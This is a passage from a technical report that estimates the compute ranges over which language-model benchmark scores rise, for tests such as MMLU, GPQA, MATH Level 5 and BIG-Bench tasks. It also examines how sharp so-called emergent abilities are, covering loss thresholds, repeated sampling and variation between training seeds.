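For MMLU, the two largest GPT-3 models give a width of 1.5 OOM and the two DeepMind models give 5.8 OOM. Both widths assume a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. The GPT-3 width depends on the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 26.0%, or 1.4% after normalisation. If that model had scored 28%, perhaps by handling lettered options slightly better, the width would be 2.4 OOM.

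For Gopher and Chinchilla, only the loss-equivalent axis gives a usable width. The two models are 0.58 OOM apart on that axis, with normalised scores of 50% and 61%. Log-odds rise by 0.44 between them, which implies a width of 5.8 OOM. Both models are in the middle of the curve, where log-odds are more reliable, but the result depends on a fitted scaling law and a raw score gap of less than 8 points.

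Estimates for BIG-Bench Hard disagree in a similar way. Ruan and colleagues' curve is 2.7 OOM wide with chain of thought and 3.5 OOM wide without it. The scores of PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra suggest a much wider curve, because they rise by only 6 points over 0.8 OOM. With a floor of 25%, which is a guess at the average chance score, and a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rise by 0.51 per OOM and the width is 8.7 OOM. With a ceiling of 95%, the width is 6.9 OOM.

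Three models from two companies are too few to show which is right, especially with such rough compute estimates. The top of a curve may well span more compute than a logistic fitted to weaker models suggests. The MMLU-Pro results of Mertens and colleagues differ in the same direction, with 4.0 OOM below the median and 9.3 above it. Overstated compute for the largest models could explain either result.

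### GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

Epoch AI reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. For MATH Level 5 the figure is 17 points. Treating these as the greatest slopes of logistic curves gives

GPQA Diamond: 1.10 × 0.75 / 0.12 = 6.9 OOM

MATH Level 5: 1.10 / 0.17 = 6.5 OOM

The factor of 0.75 is the distance from GPQA's floor of 25% to a ceiling of 100%.

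These widths are rough upper estimates, because an average slope is lower than the maximum slope. If the average covered exactly the range from 10% to 90%, the formula would use 0.8 instead of 1.10, giving widths of 5.0 and 4.7 OOM. If the GPQA data covered only normalised scores from 10% to 35%, which lie below the steepest part of the curve, an average of 12 points per OOM would imply a width of 4.3 OOM.

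Using 0.8 would also be right if the true curve were a straight line with flat ends. Ho and colleagues tried that shape across all their benchmarks, and it fitted about as well as the sigmoid, with an R² of 0.868 against the sigmoid's 0.864. Their data are therefore not enough to tell which shape is right, though the choice changes the width by more than a quarter.

The slopes are also unstable. Epoch AI's table of GPQA scores contains 14 models with compute estimates of at least 10²⁴ FLOP, and a straight line fitted to them rises by only 4 points per OOM, with a standard error of 3. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4 scored 33% with about 20 times as much. Epoch AI also discusses later models that are missing from the table, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, so the 12-point figure probably comes from a larger set. On MATH Level 5, the 12 models with compute estimates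 give a slope of 11 points per OOM, with a standard error of 7.

The table makes it possible to test how much the GPQA width depends on the cutoff and the floor.

| Models and scores used | Slope (points per OOM) | Width (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's stated trend above 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 | 6.9 |
| Same trend, floor wrongly set at 0% | 12 | 9.2 |
| 14 listed models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 21 |
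| All 20 listed models with compute estimates | 11 | 7.6 |
| All 20, with scores below chance raised to 25% | 8 | 10.4 |

Including the weaker models nearly triples the slope of the listed data, but part of that increase comes from three models that scored below chance, at least some of them because they failed to follow the answer format. A width of 21 OOM is not a serious estimate, because over a short range of compute, differences between training recipes can hide most of the effect of compute.

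Widths estimated within a single model family also disagree. The Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 8% and 22% on MATH Level 5, which gives a width of 3.9 OOM. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 22%, 39% and 45%, which gives 7.0 OOM if the smallest used about as much compute as its Llama 3 counterpart. The Llama 3.1 curve is flatter because the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose proportionally far more between versions than the 70-billion-parameter model's.

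### Converting benchmark slopes

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues offers a way around missing compute estimates. With k = 0.168, their average capability gain per natural-log unit of compute within Llama families, a benchmark with slope α has a width of

W = 1.91/(αk) = 11.4/α

Their paper lists no benchmark slopes except WinoGrande's α, which is 1 by definition. WinoGrande's width of 11.4 OOM is too large because the curve runs from 0% to 100%, while chance on a two-option test is 50%. At 75% accuracy, their curve rises by 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 per unit of capability. A logistic from 50% to 100% with the same slope at that point has an α of 1.5, which reduces the width to 7.6 OOM. The values of k for the separate Llama families, from 0.12 to 0.20, give widths of 6.4 to 10.6 OOM.

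For other benchmarks, the best published slopes are Epoch AI's, at 0.08 per index point for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI states that going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 divided by the slope, which is 55 index points on WeirdML and 21 on ARC-AGI.

We can convert index points into compute using two models that are on both scales. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale of Ho and colleagues puts them at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit of capability is worth about 24 index points. With k = 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds 2.30 × 0.168 = 0.39 units, or 9.2 points. WeirdML's transition is then 6.0 OOM wide and ARC-AGI's is 2.3 OOM. If k is between 0.12 and 0.20, WeirdML's width is 5.0 to 8.3 OOM and ARC-AGI's is 1.9 to 3.2 OOM.

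The ratio of the two widths is more reliable than either width alone. If the exchange rate is constant along the scale, an error in it changes both widths by the same factor, so WeirdML's curve is still about 2.6 times as wide as ARC-AGI's.

The rate at which the index rises with training compute may not be constant. The index values that Epoch AI lists for Llama models rise by 14 points per OOM for the first LLaMA family, 16 for Llama 2 and about 7 for Llama 3.1. Using the average of 12.5 would reduce the widths to 4.4 and 1.7 OOM. But both benchmarks have a difficulty of about 145, well above the index values of all these Llama models, so the rate for Llama 3.1, the most capable of the three families, may be more relevant. It gives widths of 7.4 and 2.8 OOM.

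The same conversion applies to two mathematics tests. On the mock AIME, 14 models with index values between 128 and 130.3 averaged 11%, while GPT-5, at about 150, scored 87% and 91% at two reasoning settings. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 20 index points, or 2.2 OOM. The mock AIME is the only row in the main table with both ends of the transition in one dataset. On the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, seven models near 138 averaged 6% and GPT-5 averaged 26%. The corrected ceiling of 57% normalises those scores to 10% and 46%, and extending the logistic gives a width of 2.7 OOM. A ceiling of 100% would give 3.1 OOM.

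Many models in these data improved through reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Their converted widths give the extra compute that would have produced the same capability gain at the Llama families' rate, rather than the compute their developers used.

### The best models at each level of compute

The logistic curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the best models would give widths directly, but their paper does not print the slopes, floors or ceilings. It does print the height of each curve at 10²⁴ FLOP:

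| Benchmark | Attainable accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% |
| MUSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |

A single data point can't determine a width. The GPQA score of 42.4% normalises to 23%, assuming a ceiling of 100%. The midpoint would be 0.5 OOM of compute above that point if the transition were 2 OOM wide, and 1.6 OOM above it if the transition were 6 OOM wide.

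Zhang and colleagues do publish log-odds slopes for their separate fit based on model size and release date. At the end of their data, the slope per log unit of parameter count is 0.76 for MATH Level 5 and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If the logarithms are natural, the widths are 2.5 and 4.1 orders of magnitude of model size. If developers increased training text in proportion to model size, compute would grow with the square of model size, and the widths would be 5.0 and 8.1 orders of magnitude of compute.

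At the start of the data, the slope was 0.25 for MATH and 0.00 for MMLU-Pro. Those slopes would imply a transition 7.6 orders of magnitude wide in model size for MATH and no rise for MMLU-Pro. The best small and large models still had similar scores on both tests, so the estimates are weak evidence of how scaling up a fixed recipe would have changed scores.

Fitting only late results can also make a transition look too wide. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on most tests, including GSM8K, had saturated by the third of four periods, and only MMLU still showed a clear rise with compute. A pooled fit to those late results would give GSM8K a very wide curve or no curve at all, although its transition takes only 2 to 3 OOM within a single model family.

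### The distribution of widths

One width per benchmark gives a rough distribution: 2.2 OOM for GSM8K and the mock AIME, 2.3 for ARC-AGI, 2.7 for BIG-Bench Hard and FrontierMath, 4.0 for MMLU-Pro, 4.7 for HellaSwag, 5.8 for MMLU, 6.0 for WeirdML, 6.5 for MATH Level 5, 6.9 for GPQA Diamond, and 7.6 for WinoGrande with the correct floor. The median is 4.4 OOM, and the middle half of the 12 widths lies between about 2.5 and 6.3.

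The median is fairly stable when the method changes for several benchmarks at once. It stays at 4.4 OOM if GPQA and MATH use 0.8 instead of 1.10, or if index points are converted at the slower Llama 3.1 rate. Replacing a single contested figure changes it more. It falls to 3.4 with the GPT-3 estimate for MMLU and rises to 5.3 with the three strong models for BIG-Bench Hard. The median is this sensitive because the sample is small and the middle of the list has a gap between 2.7 and 4.0 OOM.

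In these data, transitions on suites are not clearly wider than those on single tasks. The suites BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro and MMLU have widths of 2.7, 4.0 and 5.8 OOM. HellaSwag and WinoGrande each use one kind of question, yet their curves are at least as wide as MMLU-Pro's. Multiple-choice tests mostly have wider transitions than tests where the model has to produce an answer to a mathematics problem or puzzle. Four of the five narrowest transitions are on tests of the second kind. MATH Level 5 is an exception at 6.5 OOM, but that figure comes from a noisy pooled slope, and Llama 3 alone gives 3.9.

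Comparisons within one collection give better evidence that narrow tasks rise faster. In Finnveden's graphs, arithmetic and unscrambling rose much more abruptly than the other categories across the same eight models. Arithmetic contributed 10 benchmarks, against about 4.5 for a typical category, so the average over benchmarks accelerated sharply at the largest sizes. Weighting each category equally removed much of that acceleration. A suite can therefore look steeper partly because its average includes many narrow tasks.

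### Which benchmarks enter the data

Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark on which every model scores zero, and they stop using one that every model passes. Finnveden suggested that the 11 GPT-3 categories looked alike partly because people had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for the models of the time. Epoch AI's benchmark collection likewise prioritises tests that models haven't saturated, and its index includes only models with at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90%.

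Selecting benchmarks that are partly solved at a given time favours wide transitions. Suppose equal numbers of benchmarks have widths of 2 and 6 OOM, their midpoints are spread evenly, and compute grows steadily. A wide benchmark is then partly solved for three times as long as a narrow one, so at any moment three-quarters of the partly solved benchmarks are wide. The average width of the partly solved benchmarks is 5 OOM, compared with 4 OOM for all the benchmarks.

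Including only transitions with both ends visible would have the opposite effect, biasing the distribution of widths downwards, because wide transitions are less likely to fit within the range of available models. If those models span 5 OOM, the midpoint of a transition 2 OOM wide can fall anywhere within a 3 OOM range and leave both ends visible. For a transition 4 OOM wide, that range shrinks to 1 OOM, and a transition 6 OOM wide never fits. The mock AIME is the only benchmark here with both ends in one dataset, and as expected from this bias, its transition is one of the narrowest. Including incomplete curves makes the distribution depend on assumptions about the part nobody has measured.

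## How sharp the transitions called emergent are

Some of the incomplete curves belong to abilities that researchers have called emergent, because small models seem to lack them and larger models suddenly have them. "Suddenly" can mean that the score rises over a small range of compute, that forecasters did not predict the rise, or that the score skips intermediate values. A rise can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a rise that spans little compute may be easy to predict, while one that spans a lot can surprise everybody if nobody has tested the right models.

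### Published thresholds and the gaps between models

Wei and colleagues identified emergent abilities by looking for scores that stay close to random up to some level of training compute and are well above random beyond it. The table gives the training compute of the models on either side of several of these thresholds.

| Ability and model family | Largest model near chance (FLOP) | Next model, above chance (FLOP) | Gap (OOM) |
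|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.3 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| MMLU, GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| MMLU, Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
| MMLU, Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |

In every row except the first, the two models are about an order of magnitude apart or more. The onset lies somewhere in that gap, but the data can't show whether the score jumped or climbed steadily within it.

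Quite wide curves can fit this description. If "close to random" means a normalised score below 5% and "well above random" means one above 20%, a logistic curve rises from 5% to 20% in 1.56/β, which is about 35% of its transition width. A curve up to 3.2 OOM wide could therefore make that rise between GPT-3's two largest models. Between Chinchilla's two largest, the curve could be up to 5.1 OOM wide, which is more than the median width of 4.4 OOM in the previous section.

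Gopher's largest model has a normalised MMLU score of about 50%, and Chinchilla's has 61%. If the next smaller model in each family scored at most 5%, a logistic curve through the two models in either family is at most 2.4 OOM wide. A curve through only the two large models is much wider, at 5.8 OOM. A curve that rises quickly from chance and then climbs slowly would explain both widths, and weak models' trouble with lettered options would produce that quick start.

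The thresholds also depend on the training recipe. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although this PaLM model used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggest that better training data and architectural changes may be responsible.

The best example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" of a rise that people failed to foresee is Word in Context. GPT-3's developers thought that its failure on this test might come from its architecture or training objective, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM beat chance without a change to either, using eight times GPT-3's compute. The surprise is little evidence of how steep the curve was, because no PaLM model was trained with between 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5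 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

The creators of BIG-Bench proposed two numbers for describing how a score changes with model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the formulas. List the models from smallest to largest, and call the difference in score between each model and the next a step. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

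where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to a larger model than the highest.

If six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, every step is 10 points, and linearity and breakthroughness are both 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50%, linearity falls to 2.3 and breakthroughness rises to 50. The one large step doesn't affect the median step size, so breakthroughness is high whenever most steps are tiny compared with the total gain.

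Neither number measures width, because the formulas use compute only to put the models in order. Both numbers also depend on which part of the curve the models cover. For example, if six models are spaced 1 OOM apart on a logistic curve 2 OOM wide, with the largest at the midpoint, breakthroughness is 46. If all six models have 1,000 times as much compute, it is 11, even though the curve is the same. A task can therefore stop being seen as an example of sudden progress just because developers train bigger models.

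Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by eye. They classed 58 as rising smoothly, 67 as emergent and 45 as flat, and the other 40 fell outside these groups. The smooth group includes general knowledge, questions from Wikidata, unit conversion and counting objects. The emergent group includes unscrambling words, modified arithmetic, logical deduction and transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet.

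A task's subject predicts its group poorly. Tasks with the keyword "arithmetic" or "mathematics" were emergent less often than many others, and several simple arithmetic tasks are in the smooth group. Tasks on analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding were emergent most often. The classification depends on the models available in 2022. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 first rose above chance with a PaLM model, so those 42 would have looked flat at the start of that year.

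### Four emergent tasks with more models

Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models instead of a handful, and found steep but smooth S-curves on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The fitted slopes and intercepts give the following widths, with compute in Llama-2-equivalent FLOP.

| Task | β per OOM | Normalised score of 10% | 50% | 90% | Width (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
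| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 10²²·² | 10²²·⁶ | 10²³·⁰ | 0.8 |
| Persian question answering | 2.32 | 10²³·⁷ | 10²⁴·⁶ | 10²⁵·⁶ | 1.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 10²²·⁰ | 10²³·⁰ | 10²⁴·⁰ | 2.0 |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 10²³·⁰ | 10²⁴·¹ | 10²⁵·² | 2.2 |

All four transitions are narrower than those of most benchmarks in the previous section. At the compute levels of GPT-3's four largest models, the subtraction curve gives scores of 0.6%, 5%, 19% and 99%. A graph with only those points would show little progress and then a jump to a near-perfect score at the largest model.

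The subtraction width is also the least certain. To make the forecast harder, Ruan and colleagues fitted the arithmetic curves only to models trained with at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute. The fitted equation for subtraction gives by far the most weight to a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. That test has no obvious connection with subtraction, so the weight may reflect differences between a few model families. For Persian questions and unscrambling, the top of the curve is uncertain because both midpoints lie beyond Llama 2 70B, which would score 16% and 43% according to the fits.

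Ruan and colleagues published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The predictions for the four tasks fit the newer models' results well. On phonetic transliteration, which they also studied, their forecast for stronger models predicted the rise in performance but not its exact course.

This success is strong evidence that these rises could have been foreseen. But the equations predict a model's score on one task from its scores on standard benchmarks, so a forecaster still has to know how those benchmark scores will change with more compute. Predictions from a single model family were less reliable. Ruan and colleagues used one family to predict scores on the two arithmetic tasks and another for the other two tasks, and in each pair the extrapolation worked for one task and failed for the other.

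A smooth curve pooled across model families can't rule out jumps within each family. If each family acquired an ability in one step, but at different amounts of compute, the average over many families would still look smooth.

### Success rates close to zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues use repeated sampling, which tests more directly whether a flat stretch of a curve is really flat. Their results for two HumanEval programming problems show how such curves begin. The compute figures come from the parameter and token counts of their models.

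| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 35% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 36% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 57% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 80% | 0.8% |

Interpolating between the models shows the success rate on the easier problem rising from 10% to 80% over about 2.1 OOM of training compute. Fitting the power law for −ln P, where P is the success rate, gives a full transition width of 3.3 OOM. Because this is a single problem scored pass or fail, the gradual rise can't come from mixing easy and hard questions or from giving partial credit.

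The harder problem is still near the floor, and its width is very uncertain. Its success rate grew 13-fold over the last 1.0 OOM. A logistic curve through the last and third-last points has a width of 1.7 OOM, and a power law through the same points has a width of 7.1 OOM. The success rates also match 1, 3 and 13 successes in 1,600 attempts, so the first rate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

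Researchers can therefore use low success rates to predict that performance will rise, but not how fast. These rates can also be misleading. Hu, Liu and colleagues found that improvement sped up on the five tasks with unusual patterns in the prompt. For these tasks, the plots of ln(−ln P) against the logarithm of model size bent downwards instead of following the straight line of the ordinary power law.

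They propose that a model may contain several circuits, or groups of components, that can each solve the task. If circuit i alone would give −ln Pᵢ = cᵢN^(−αᵢ), where N is the number of parameters, and the model always uses its best circuit, then

ln(−ln P) = the smallest of (ln cᵢ − αᵢ ln N)

Each term is a straight line, so a curve that follows the smallest of them can only bend downwards. The best circuit at first may be one that works slightly better but improves slowly, until a circuit that improves faster overtakes it. If the exponent for compute were 0.15 before the changeover and 0.3 after it, a forecaster with only the early data would estimate a width of 8.9 OOM, while the later trend implies 4.5 OOM.

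A mixture of two circuits fitted the data better than a single power law, but it has more parameters, and each task had only 20 test questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

Their results also don't match the earlier labels. Wei and colleagues had listed the tasks with unusual patterns, as a group, among those that rise smoothly, and had listed guessing films from emoji as emergent. But in the small models of Hu, Liu and colleagues, guessing films from emoji followed the ordinary power law. The models and prompts differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a curve that looks smooth at one scale can be hard to predict at another.

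### Thresholds in pretraining loss

The best case for a real threshold comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which followed models trained on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of its 12 benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Models of all three sizes in the paper rose above chance at the same loss. Another 28 models, each trained with at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, stayed close to chance on all four of these benchmarks.

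The paper defines an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Its formula sets the normalised score to 0 when the loss L is above a threshold η, and to f(L) when L is below η, where f rises as L falls.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option or with the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved, but only towards 0.75, because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning to pick the right ones. A Brier score can therefore fall smoothly while a model learns nothing about the questions themselves.

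Other continuous measures show something similar. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-Bench tasks with high linearity to six with high breakthroughness. Performance on the six rose steeply once perplexity on a validation text fell below 8. In models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the perplexities of correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of 2.08, which is close to the 2.2 above, but this may be a coincidence because the texts and tokenizers differ. On three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found that the slope of the loss on the correct answer also changed at the threshold.

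One objection is that the threshold comes from the question format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced lettered options with cloze prompts, the flat stretch on MMLU became less pronounced. The loss paper's counterexample is RACE, where scores rose from the beginning even though this reading test also has multiple-choice exam questions and a similar prompt. The paper suggests that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder, but does not test this explanation. Format and difficulty could both matter, since a model that can't yet connect a letter with an option may still find the answer when the prompt includes the passage.

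The flat stretch may also be an average of opposite trends. Wu and Lo found that performance on MMLU's easy questions got worse while performance on its hard ones improved, keeping the overall score near chance. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because the researchers tested continuous scores only on the two multiple-choice exams.

Even a perfectly real threshold tells a forecaster little about width. Suppose the score is 0 above the threshold and then rises in a straight line as the loss falls, reaching 100% only when the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove, is gone. If reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−γ), the width is

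W = log₁₀(9)/γ = 0.95/γ

With γ = 0.15, the score reaches 10% 0.3 OOM after the threshold and takes another 6.4 OOM to reach 90%. If the straight line reaches 100% when half of the reducible loss at the threshold is gone, the width from 10% to 90% is only 1.6 OOM. The start is equally abrupt in both cases, so a benchmark curve with a sharp corner at the bottom can still be among the widest. The paper describes the climb after the threshold as gradual on the four benchmarks that have one.

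### Training runs that succeed or fail

Curves of benchmark scores are nearly always based on one training run per model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines what happens when researchers repeat each run many times with different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score. The most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. A developer who trained one model of each size would probably have seen that jump.

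The first successes came at smaller sizes, appearing abruptly once the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is the component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) No run succeeded below these sizes. The paper interprets them as the minimum capacity for the task, which may be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

The number of runs at each model size affects how sharp a transition looks. Suppose each run scores either 0 or 100%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 50% to 90% over three model sizes spaced 1 OOM apart. The average score over many runs has a transition width of 2 OOM. A developer with one run per size has an 81% chance of seeing the score start at 0, end at 100% and jump once in between, and a 10% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one succeeded.

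The same split appeared in a real language model, though in an artificial setting. The researchers took Qwen2.5 0.5B, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, one group of runs stayed close to zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored about chance or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run already reached that level at 10%. The runs still formed two groups when measured by loss on the answers, but only one when measured by ordinary training loss.

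The runs in the lower group scored near zero on a four-option test, where guessing would score about 25%, so they were not giving valid answers. The experiment shows that learning the format can depend on luck, but it is weaker evidence about the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. Resetting part of a trained model is also a poor substitute for retraining it from scratch.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by using ordinary Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

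Within a run, the change was close to a jump. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart. At step 50,000, that interval is 2% more compute, or less than 0.01 OOM. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads that had begun to attend to the right earlier tokens. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the previous checkpoint produced most of the improvement.

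This is good evidence that a model can acquire a skill almost at once. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the probability itself jumped. But each test used a single prompt with a single correct token. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design partly because prompts for the same task begin to work at slightly different times, so combining them would blur the jump.

Averaging over a whole benchmark blurs the jump much more. Suppose a score is the average of 100 skills, and each run has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. The scores of different runs then have a standard deviation of only 5 points, against 50 points for a single skill. The benchmark score rises smoothly and looks much the same for every seed, even though each skill is learned in a jump. A skill that every question needs, such as answering with a letter, is an exception, because a run that lacks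 it fails the whole test.

Nobody knows how often large models split in this way, because training one many times would be far too expensive. In the experiments above, larger models usually succeeded more reliably. This is only weak evidence that they would also be reliable on harder skills, which may be barely learnable for a large model, as repetition is for a small one.

### Which tasks rise sharply

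Of the tasks measured, short, exact operations improve over the narrowest range of training compute. Three-digit subtraction takes about 0.8 orders of magnitude and two-digit multiplication about 2.0. Unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and solving GSM8K's word problems with written-out reasoning also take about two. These rises are all steep enough to look like jumps when a developer's models are an order of magnitude apart in compute.

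Even a test of a narrow subject can rise over a wide range of compute. The single programming problem in the table above takes 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. Broad exams such as MMLU can rise above chance quickly and still take several orders of magnitude to approach their ceiling. For these exams, "emergent" describes only the start of the curve, and a forecaster who assumes the whole transition is as fast as its start will expect saturation far too early.

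How predictable a rise is depends on the evidence available. GPT-3's scores did not suggest that a larger model of the same kind would beat chance on Word in Context, but results on other benchmarks did predict the steep rises in arithmetic and unscrambling. On tasks where guessing scores zero, sampling many answers to each question can reveal progress even earlier.

The only nearly discontinuous jumps in this evidence are in single skills within single training runs of small models. Across model sizes, every transition width in this section is compatible with a continuous curve. On the addition task, the average over seeds changed gradually even where some runs succeeded and others failed. A developer who trains one large model sees the result of only one run, so if each run either learns a skill or fails to, the average curve shows the chance that the run will learn it, not the score it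 will get.
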